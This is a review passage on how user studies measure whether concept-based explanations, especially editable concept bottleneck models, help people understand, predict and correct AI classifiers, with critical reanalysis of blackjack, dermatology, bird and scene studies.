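Researchers can also ask participants to judge whether each of the model's answers is right, then compute the share of wrong answers they reject. A person who rejects every answer gets a perfect score, so researchers also need the share of right answers that the person rejects. In a related test called failure prediction, participants predict the model's output, and researchers score only the cases where the model was wrong.

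An experienced dermatologist may reject a wrong diagnosis without looking at the concepts, so catching errors can reflect medical knowledge more than understanding of the model. A fair test compares people who see the concepts with equally skilled people who see only the diagnosis. Errors are also scarce in a realistic test. Bogani and colleagues gave each participant ten cases, two of which the model got wrong, so each person could catch neither, one or both errors. Detecting differences between groups therefore requires many participants.

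In other studies, researchers ask people to find a systematic fault, such as a classifier's reliance on image backgrounds, and report how many succeed. Participants who know they are looking for a fault are probably more suspicious than ordinary users, so their success rate may overestimate how often ordinary users would notice it.

### Team accuracy

For someone using a model at work, the most practical measure is team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions made with the model's help. When there are only two possible answers, it is

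team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where p is the model's own accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and b is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. If the model is right 80% of the time, raising a by ten percentage points adds eight points to team accuracy, and raising b by ten points adds only two.

Team accuracy therefore rises mostly when people accept the model's answers. A novice who would get 60% alone can reach 80% by copying the model without understanding it. A team score higher than both the person's and the model's scores alone is stronger evidence of understanding, and reporting a and b separately shows where the gain came from.

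Concepts can also raise team accuracy because people learn about the task from them. A novice who sees "striped chest" in a list learns where to look on a sparrow, and may then identify birds more accurately even while ignoring the model's scores. A printed field guide could provide the same benefit.

### Agreement with the model

Many studies report agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. Rong and colleagues list it as a common measure of "observed trust", as opposed to the trust people report in questionnaires. Suppose three people use a model that is right on eight of ten cases, each with two possible answers.

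| | Right answers accepted (of 8) | Wrong answers accepted (of 2) | Agreement (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Person B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Person C | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Person A always follows the model. Person B wrongly rejects one good answer but catches both of the model's errors. A agrees with the model more often, but B makes better decisions, and only B can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. An explanation that made people like B act like A would increase their agreement with the model but make their decisions less accurate.

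Furby and colleagues use the rate at which people agree with a model as a proxy for trust, and treat a rate above the model's accuracy as a sign of overtrust. If a model gets eight of ten answers right, this method would flag a participant who accepts all ten. It would miss a participant who accepts both wrong answers and rejects two right ones, because that person's agreement rate is also 80%. Rong and colleagues describe a more informative approach, which counts agreement with wrong answers as overtrust and disagreement with right ones as undertrust.

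People can also agree with a model without relying on it. If someone is right 90% of the time and never looks at the model's answer, they will agree with an 80%-accurate model in about 74% of cases, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

### What people say about the model

The easiest method is to ask people. The System Causability Scale is a questionnaire about the quality of explanations, with ten statements such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". Participants rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers divide the total by the maximum of 50. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who answers "neutral" throughout scores 0.6. Furby and colleagues treat 0.68 as average.

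In Furby and colleagues' blackjack study, people who used the accurate model without any explanations still rated its explanations 0.74, the same score as some groups that could see and edit concepts. A score of 0.74 is therefore weak evidence that concepts helped anyone understand the model. Furby and colleagues suggest that scores were similar because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

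Bogani and colleagues measured trust similarly, by averaging eight ratings of statements such as "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". A higher average isn't necessarily better, because a user who notices that the encoder keeps missing striped chests has good reason to trust the model less. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in each classification, which is useful mainly alongside accuracy, since people can be confident and wrong.

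How well people think they understand a model often differs from how well they perform on tests of that understanding. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their test performance. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, participants rated their understanding lower after they had to apply it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until they try to use or explain it.

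### Misleading tasks and ratings

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the easier methods give the same results as real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered with 75% accuracy and explained its answers either by showing four photographs of meals it identified as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. The ingredient list resembles a CBM's concepts, but participants could not edit it.

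In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, with the true fat content on the screen. In the second, 102 different people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's answers with explanations of both types, 19 received only the answers, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
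| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, and 62% preferred that version. People who made real decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. A developer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance, and one who asked users for their preference after real decisions would have chosen the version with which they caught fewer errors. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would also have missed the problem, because it didn't differ significantly between the two explanations.

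Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Predicting an AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim it or ignore it. A follow-up supports this, in which 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder. The differences in trust were small, about a quarter of a point or less on a five-point scale, but the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

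Across the comparison groups, people got 46% right alone, 68% when they saw the AI's answers, and 74% when they also saw its explanations. Explanations therefore helped, but only enough to bring people about level with the AI, which got 75% right. People who saw no explanations still rated their understanding of how the AI made its recommendations at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those who saw them.

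### What to compare with what

Rong and colleagues warn that when a study compares explanations only with each other, one will always come out best, even if none is better than no explanation. A fair test of an editable CBM needs at least four groups, each adding one thing to the group before it.

| Condition | What participants get | What the comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
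| No help | The case alone | |
| Label-only support | The model's answer as well | The value of the model's advice |
| Concepts shown | The concept scores as well | The value of seeing concepts |
| Concepts editable | Controls for changing the scores as well | The value of being able to edit |

Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to these four conditions. They point out that earlier studies lacked some of these conditions. In the dermatology study by Furby and colleagues, every doctor could edit concepts, so the study could not separate the effect of editing from the effect of seeing the concepts or getting a second opinion. The blackjack study had a group without explanations, but participants played without the model only in a single opening game.

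Researchers need to randomly assign who edits the model, because people who choose to edit may be more motivated or more careful and might have done better even without editing. Some researchers also show one group random explanations, to check whether people respond to the content or just to having more on the screen.

In the study by Bogani and colleagues, label-only support came from the same CBM with its concepts hidden. Both groups therefore got identical answers, including the same mistakes, so any difference in their decisions must come from the concepts. However, a CBM with hidden concepts is an imperfect stand-in for a standard deep network, which might be more accurate, as it was on the bird photographs in the 2020 comparison. If showing a CBM's concepts raised team accuracy from 80% to 83%, for example, a separately trained network that is right 87% of the time could still lead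 to better decisions without any explanation.

A standard network would also make different mistakes, which users might find easier or harder to notice. Developers can add explanations to it, such as similar examples or a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Hiding a CBM's concepts is a good way to test whether seeing them helps. To decide between a CBM and a standard network, researchers need a fifth group that uses a real standard network, although any difference could then come from the networks' accuracy as well as from the concepts.

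### How often researchers test with people

Most papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, include no test with people. The lowest estimate of the share that do is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers in a publication database, and 253 of them mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had tested a method with people. The estimate is almost certainly too low, because this search missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

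In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 11% claimed to include a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The share with user studies was higher at a 2025 computer-vision conference (19%) and a 2025 language-processing conference (20%). The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found that a third of papers offered only anecdotal evidence and, as cited by Suh and colleagues, that one in five included tests with users. The share of explainability papers at major conferences that include user studies is probably between a tenth and a fifth.

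Developers of concept-based models could excuse skipping such tests by saying that their models are interpretable by design. Suh and colleagues and the 2022 review both describe papers whose authors considered evaluation unnecessary for this reason. But examining a model's design can establish only what information the model displays, and people may still misread that information.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which presents a way to build a CBM from an existing vision model, includes an internal survey with 39 responses. Volunteers said whether they agreed with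 three statements about each explanation. They saw only images that the models had classified correctly, so the survey couldn't show whether the concepts would help anyone notice a mistake.

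## Can people predict a model's output or spot its biases from its concepts?

In most studies where people could see but not edit a model's concepts, the concepts helped them only slightly in predicting the model's output. The concepts rarely helped people find a bias they weren't already looking for. However, most of these studies used ordinary networks and attached the concepts after training, so not every result applies to concept bottleneck models (CBMs).

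### Predicting the output

In the scene study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 online workers predicted which of four answers a network would give. Three groups made their predictions by ticking concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and software converted the ticks into scores. A fourth group had only ten example photographs for each scene.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
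|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Random guessing would give 25%. The best concept group beat the example group by less than five points, which could easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of 24 and 30 points in groups of 25.

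The concept groups' scores are also a poor measure of how well people could predict the model's output. For these groups, the researchers counted the scene that the software scored highest as the participant's prediction, whatever the participant thought. The study included only photographs that the explanations fitted, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors therefore came from concepts that people overlooked or ticked by mistake.

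Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) ran a test closer to a true CBM in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*. They trained one concept encoder to detect 278 bird features and connected it to different label predictors. One was the usual weighted sum. Another, SPAM, also weighted pairs of concepts, so that two features could count for more together than separately. The researchers compared these with a deep network that used the same concepts. They explained the deep network with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model's behaviour around a single case with a weighted sum.

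Each version had 150 participants, who studied eight photographs with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw explanations for five new photographs, but not the photographs, and said which species the model had predicted. Each explanation listed the seven most important terms.

| Label predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with pairs (SPAM) | 71% |
| Weighted sum | 67% |
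| Deep network explained by LIME | 65% |

Guessing would score 50%. SPAM's lead over both alternatives was statistically significant, though only narrowly over the plain weighted sum (p = 0.04, one-sided). People scored just two points higher with the plain sum than with a deep network and an approximate explanation. All three scores are probably too high, because the researchers excluded everyone who got the first question wrong. Participants could also answer correctly by remembering which features had appeared with which species, without learning how much each feature counted. Every version used the same concept encoder, so the study doesn't compare a CBM with a network that predicts species directly from pixels.

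Concepts can also help people predict an ordinary network's output. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches a trained network's inner values for recurring patterns and illustrates each with pieces of images. In one example, a network labels an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traces the mistake to patterns resembling dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people clearing snow. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of three test scenarios.

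### Recent tests with language models in place of people

Some newer studies avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a language model make the predictions. In *ConSim* (2025), the language model receives a task description and examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without concepts, and then predicts the classifier's output for new texts.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a language model that gave only true answers would score 50%. Given only a task description and the names of the possible answers, the language models still scored over 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Adding concepts helped three of the four language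 models only slightly and did not help the fourth.

The content of the concepts often made little difference. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist concept with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another produced "scholarship" and "professor" and counted them as evidence against dentist, but the two methods had the same average scores. Concepts helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly classified the texts themselves and paid little attention to the explanations. People who know the subject can do the same, but these results don't show how often they do.

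Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a text classifier with a concept bottleneck and used a language model during training to favour concepts that the language model could describe in words. They had people predict the classifier's output, and they report that their concepts were easier to understand than those of other concept-based methods. This comparison is better evidence of which concepts to show than of whether showing concepts helps.

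### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their participants took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and recognised a smaller share of them. But prediction accuracy barely changed, so the recommendation is based on effort and preference. Participants also chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts after being shown how often each size matched the network's predictions. Most chose 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. The best number may be lower when people have only the explanation to work from. Dubey and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths and found that people predicted best with seven terms, for both SPAM and LIME.

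A CBM scores the concepts itself, so users don't normally have to tick them, but checking those scores for errors takes much the same work. In the scene study, going from 8 to 32 concepts added about 1.2 seconds per concept. At that rate, checking all 112 concepts in the 2020 bird model would take over two minutes per photograph.

One solution is to use only the most informative concepts for each case. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) trained a model that can work with any subset of its concepts. For each photograph, it starts with the full list and repeatedly drops the concept whose removal leaves the prediction most certain. With 6 of 28 bird concepts, such as "wing colour", it identified 76.1% of birds correctly, about the same as with all 28 (75.3%).

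Barker and colleagues had 30 online participants look at 30 photographs each and tick the concepts they considered relevant to identifying the species. The model was less accurate with these 900 selections than with random selections of the same size. Participants often picked general features such as shape and bill length. They rarely picked the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, and some said they had trouble understanding such terms. Selections for the same photograph differed between participants by an average of 9.6 concepts.

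The participants' choices show that a short list of concepts is hard to design, because the concepts users find natural may have little effect on the answer, while the most informative ones may be features users can't check. The choices don't show that participants misunderstood the model, since the question was about the bird and the participants weren't necessarily bird experts.

### Finding what a model relies on

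*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) tested whether concepts reveal a model's biases better than a simple comparison of its inputs and outputs. The researchers generated images of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are built from blocks and differ in leg position. In the training images, colour and block shape were also related to animal type. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to see which ones the trained network used. Leg position had the strongest effect, followed by colour and block shape. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

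The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. One group saw 50 images in five columns, sorted by how strongly the network favoured each animal. Another saw counterfactuals, which were series of images that changed gradually as the network's answer moved from one animal to the other. The third saw five unnamed concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, each shown through example images with highlighted regions. All participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The results below are for the 192 people left after the researchers removed careless or badly confused answers.

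| Attribute | Relevant? | Correct with sorted images | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Participants who saw concepts did worse than random guessing on every attribute. Their comments suggest this was because the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's answer (0.21 to 0.34). Sixt and colleagues had predicted the poor result before collecting data, because highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same place.

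They had adapted their concept method from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), which included its own experiment with people. Participants named each concept, and the researchers measured how consistent the names were. People could agree on what a group of images has in common without knowing how the concept affects the network's answer.

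Only 59% of the people who saw the sorted images identified the colour bias. Many participants expected a relevant colour to appear in every image of one animal, so they dismissed colour when they found exceptions. A CBM's table of weights might help, because it can show that colour influences the answer without determining it, but Sixt and colleagues did not test such a table.

Biases are even harder to find when the relevant concept isn't on the list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on misleading cues, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of hands. They examined the networks with TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept the user specifies. TCAV detected the tag when they tested for it directly. When they tested only medical concepts,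 the flawed network's results were statistically indistinguishable from a sound one's. TCAV also had trouble detecting a blurred background, even when they tested for blur.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

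| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concepts rejected the flawed model. Without the warning, concepts made people somewhat more cautious than predictions alone, but so did heat maps. Concepts seem most useful for confirming a suspicion, which can help a developer who already has a list of likely faults, but end users often won't have one.

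### Learning a task from concepts

The clearest benefits came from a study that tested whether concepts can help people learn a game. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) had people play three scored games, watch an expert program with or without explanations, then play three more games unaided. In Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, a concept explanation might recommend column 4 because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". The 75 participants were split into five groups of 15. Those who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information about the program's move, only the move, or the move with numerical values for the alternatives.

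In Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the same kind of explanation didn't help. The program acts so often that people saw many nearly identical reasons, mostly about speed, tilt and fuel. Das and colleagues tried removing the concepts that weren't urgent and combining repeated actions, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps, into one explanation. Among the 105 participants, again 15 per condition, only those whose explanations had both changes improved significantly more than people without explanations.

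These results show that concepts can be good teaching material, but they don't show that people understood the program. A separate model matched each move to a concept using rules the researchers had written, so an explanation could give a good reason for a move without describing how the program chose it. In Connect 4, that model picked the wrong explanation about 14% of the time. The measure of improvement also favoured concepts, because it was the average reward per move under the scheme used to train the program, which gave credit for the same things the explanations mentioned. Players could therefore raise their scores by making more three-in-a-rows, even if they didn't win more often.

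### Why the results differ

How useful concepts appear depends heavily on what they are compared with. In the Connect 4 study, the other groups saw at most a move and some numbers, which give a beginner little to learn from. Sixt and colleagues compared concepts with 50 sorted images, which let people look for patterns themselves. Anyone with access to a standard deep network can produce such a display from its predictions, so a CBM's concepts should outperform the display before developers call them an advance in transparency.

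The form of the concepts matters too. A player can check a short phrase like "Creates a three-in-a-row" against the board. With an unnamed highlight over an entire animal, people have to guess what the concept is and why it matters. But named concepts can also be hard to spot. Participants in the scene study missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even when they had only eight to look for.

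Finally, the tasks require different knowledge. A player can use a good reason for a move without knowing whether it explains the program's choice. Someone predicting a model's output needs to know how much each concept affects that output, and someone looking for a bias may need to think of a concept that nobody has listed.

### What carries over to concept bottleneck models

An explanation attached to an ordinary network is a second model that approximates the first, and it can be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. A CBM with a linear label predictor avoids this problem because the weights shown are the ones that produce the answer.

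Another of their findings casts doubt on attached explanations that use plausible concepts. On a measure of detection accuracy that adjusts for how common each item is, simple models scored a median of 7.6% at detecting concepts, while the classifier scored a median of 37.5% at recognising scenes. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding the shower, even if an explanation lists "shower" as important. A CBM, by contrast, has to use its score for "shower", even if that score is inaccurate.

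The poor results with unnamed concepts in the Peeky and Stretchy study are therefore weak evidence of how people would do with a CBM that has a row labelled "colour". The limits on time and recognition are more likely to apply to such a model. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested weighted sums of named concepts, which is the form of explanation a linear CBM provides, and people have to look for "striped chest" in the photograph whichever model lists it.

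Cues outside the concept list are also still a problem, though a less visible one. A CBM for knee X-rays has no concept for a hospital tag, but its concept encoder could learn to raise the score for bone spurs whenever the tag appears. A radiologist who compared the score with the X-ray might notice that there are no spurs, but she couldn't tell from the list of concepts that the tag was responsible.

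## What did the first studies of people editing concepts find?

In the first two studies of people working with an editable CBM, edits often made the concepts more accurate but didn't clearly improve people's decisions. Furby and colleagues ran both studies, one with blackjack players and one with dermatology clinicians. They conclude in their abstract that CBMs "improve interpretability compared to standard DNNs" (deep neural networks). Their main evidence is that people agreed with the model more often, which can happen without any gain in understanding. A more persuasive result, from the doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025), is that players who could see and edit all the concepts were more likely to mention what was wrong with a faulty model.

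### The two studies

The 104 blackjack players each played 15 games, the first without a model. In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. At each move, players could take another card, stop, or surrender the hand for a smaller loss. A CBM read a picture of the cards, scored concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card, and recommended a move. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the score.

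Half of the players had a model whose recommendations were right 98.9% of the time. The other half had one that was right 81.3% of the time. The researchers had trained this second model on a deck whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the study, so it often misread those cards.

Each model had four groups of 13 players. The first group saw only the recommended move, and the second also saw the three top-scoring concepts. The third saw all the concepts, with a slider for changing each one. The fourth had the sliders plus heat maps of the pixels that affected each concept. Players who could edit concepts also saw more of them, so the study can't isolate the effect of editing.

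In the other study, the 12 clinicians each diagnosed the same ten photographs, which showed either a melanoma, which is a skin cancer, or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The model scored 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly. All the clinicians could edit the concepts, and half also had heat maps.

### What showing the concepts did

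The clearest comparison in the blackjack study is between players who saw only the recommended move and players who also saw three concepts.

| | Agreement, accurate model | Agreement, inaccurate model | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only | 79.8% | 70.4% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 84.5% | 73.9% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

With both models combined, the increases were statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.036) and for correct moves (p = 0.042). But the researchers used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test, which also allows for concepts making things worse, would double these values to 0.072 and 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Concepts could realistically have made things worse, since Buçinca and colleagues had already found that people caught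 fewer of an AI's errors with one kind of explanation than with another. The margins of error for agreement are also too small. They are about the size they would be if every move were independent evidence, but one person's moves tend to resemble each other.

The share of correct moves rose by 6.4 percentage points with the accurate model and 3.3 with the inaccurate one, each with a standard error of about 3.6. If the concepts had mainly helped players catch the model's mistakes, the gain should have been larger with the inaccurate model. A simpler explanation is that the concepts spared players some arithmetic. A beginner who reads that the hand adds up to 16 doesn't have to count it, and may play better without learning anything about how the model chooses a move.

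Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. The accurate model recommended the guide's move about 99% of the time, so players' accuracy should almost match how often they agreed with the model. Yet their accuracy was five to seven points higher. Averaging accuracy by player and agreement by move may explain part of the gap. Furby also breaks accuracy down by players' self-rated skill, and nine of the ten subgroups score above the reported overall average of 83.6%, which isn't possible if both tables measure the same thing. Differences of a few points in this study are therefore weak evidence.

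### How editing affected agreement

Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could edit concepts did so. Their 243 edits affected just 60 moves across 728 games. Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 edits on 32 of the 120 images they diagnosed between them, and two of them made almost 60 of those edits.

Furby and colleagues report that blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they edited something and 77.1% of the others, a difference that was also significant (p = 0.041, one-tailed). But an edit can change the model's answer, and the 86.7% includes matches with any answer the model gave before, during or after the edits.

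| What counts as agreement | Blackjack, 60 edited moves | Dermatology, 32 edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the model's first answer | 76.7% | 65.6% |
| Matching its answer after the last edit | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Matching any answer it gave | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| *Cases without edits, for comparison* | *77.1%* | *81.8%* |

On the edited moves, players agreed with the model's first answer about as often as they did on the unedited moves. They agreed with its final answer on four more of the 60 moves. This made their agreement with the final answer about six percentage points higher than their agreement on unedited moves, with a standard error of about five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

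Counting a match with any of the model's answers especially inflates agreement when there are only two possible answers. A clinician whose edits switch the diagnosis from melanoma to keratosis has seen both, so her own diagnosis will match one of them whatever she decides. The researchers write that the clinicians' agreement rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after editing. That whole rise comes from the way of counting, because the clinicians agreed with the model's final answer exactly as often as with its first.

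Furby expected agreement to rise because people would presumably keep editing until the model gave the answer they wanted. That is a reasonable guess, but it undermines agreement as a measure of trust. A player who is sure she should stop can move the sliders until the model recommends stopping, without trusting it any more than before.

### How editing affected decisions

Blackjack players who edited concepts made the correct move 84.7% of the time, and everyone else 83.3%. (The published table reverses these two figures, but the margins of error and the results for the separate groups suggest the labels are swapped.) The difference was far from significant, whether the researchers compared the editors with players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or with those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195).

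The results look more interesting when split by model.

| Correct moves, players with sliders | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Never edited, had heat maps | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Edited, had heat maps | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps when the model makes mistakes. It may, since there is then something to correct. But each pair of rows splits 13 people into two groups, and the players chose their own group. Players who looked closely enough to notice a wrong card total might have played better even without a slider.

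The researchers also suspect that editing led players to over-trust the accurate model, because editing raised agreement without raising accuracy. But the model was right 99% of the time, so "over-trust" seems the wrong term for agreeing with it. More likely, players' experiments made its recommendations worse. On the moves players chose to edit, the model was right every time before any edits and 90–100% of the time after one to three edits. Furby expected players who were only experimenting to restore the scores afterwards, which would have made about half of all edits reversals. Only 15 of the 84 edits to the accurate model were reversals. He also points out that overwriting a score erases useful information about how sure the model was of that concept.

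Clinicians who edited at least one image got 78.6% of their diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for those who never edited, a difference of less than half an image over the editors' 70 diagnoses. Clinicians with heat maps got 81.7% right and those without got 75.0%, but this is a difference of only four images out of 60 (p = 0.09). Overall, the clinicians were more accurate than the model, which got 70% right. No group worked without the model, so its effect on their accuracy is unknown.

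Furby and colleagues conclude from clinicians' agreement rates that editing helped them trust the model about as much as it deserved. On images without edits, clinicians agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy, which the researchers interpret as over-trust. On edited images, clinicians agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, close to 70%.

A simpler explanation fits equally well. Clinicians who already doubt a diagnosis are more likely to move the sliders, so the edited images would include more of the cases where they disagreed. The model's 70% accuracy is also for all ten images, and it may have been higher or lower on the ones clinicians chose to edit.

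### Why better concepts didn't lead to better answers

After clinicians edited the dermatology model's concept scores, the scores were generally as accurate as before or more so. The same was true when players edited the inaccurate blackjack model's scores. But only the inaccurate blackjack model gave better answers as a result. The dermatology model's diagnoses stayed about as accurate as before or became slightly worse. In the simulations by Koh and colleagues, by contrast, a program filled in the true concept values and errors fell steadily.

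Most edits didn't change the answer. Of the clinicians' 93 edits, 14 changed the diagnosis, and of the players' 243 edits, 29 changed the recommended move. Some concepts have little influence on the answer. In other cases the answer was already right, so correcting a concept could only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong.

Correcting a concept can make the model's answer wrong if two errors had been cancelling out. The sparrow model has weights of +2.0 for striped chest, +0.5 for white throat and −1.5 for warm-coloured eyebrow. Suppose the bird is a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest and, unusually, a warm-coloured eyebrow, and the model misses both features.

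| | Striped chest | White throat | Warm-coloured eyebrow | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | Savannah (right) |
| User corrects the eyebrow | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −1.5 | Le Conte's (wrong) |
| User also corrects the chest | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.9 | Savannah (right) |

After the first edit, the concepts are more accurate but the answer is wrong, so a user who stops there has made the model's answer worse with a correct edit. The program Koh and colleagues used could keep correcting values until all of them were right, but the clinicians changed an average of only 2.5 concepts on the images they edited. The dermatology model got 91.2% of concepts right on its test data, which leaves about two errors per image among 22 concepts.

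Blackjack has a similar problem. Each concept is either present or absent, so the model presumably had a separate concept for every possible total. To change a misread 13 into an 18, a player has to turn one concept down and another up, and between those edits the model has a hand with two totals or none. Having separate concepts may also explain why the inaccurate model got 96.4% of its concepts right but only 81.3% of its moves. Most concepts are absent from any given hand, and each one correctly marked absent counts toward concept accuracy, but misreading the total is enough to produce a bad move.

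The sliders may have added to the difficulty. Both label predictors had learned from concept values of exactly 0 or 1, but people could choose anything in between, and the average edit moved a score by only about half the slider's range. For example, a clinician who raises the score for the concept "scale" from 0.3 to 0.6 has corrected it by the researchers' measure, which counts anything above 0.5 as present. But the label predictor then receives a value unlike those it was trained on.

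A more basic problem was that the dermatology model's label predictor had been trained on a different task from the one clinicians were given. It had learned to separate malignant from benign conditions of many kinds. A dermatologist advised the researchers that this wasn't a realistic question for a clinician, so they chose images of one malignant and one benign condition and relabelled the model's two outputs "malignant melanoma" and "seborrhoeic keratosis". The features that best separate those two conditions aren't necessarily the ones that separate malignant from benign conditions in general. Clinicians may have corrected the features that distinguish melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, while the model was still classifying conditions as malignant or benign.

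Furby and colleagues blame a mismatch between the concepts people consider important and the ones the model relies on. They cite Barker and colleagues, whose participants picked bird features that were little use to the model. The mismatch is probably part of the explanation, but their results can't separate it from the others. People also had no easy way to discover what the model relied on. Both label predictors were small two-layer networks, in which the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others. Unlike the concepts in the sparrow table, these had no fixed weights to display, so people had to learn by trial and error.

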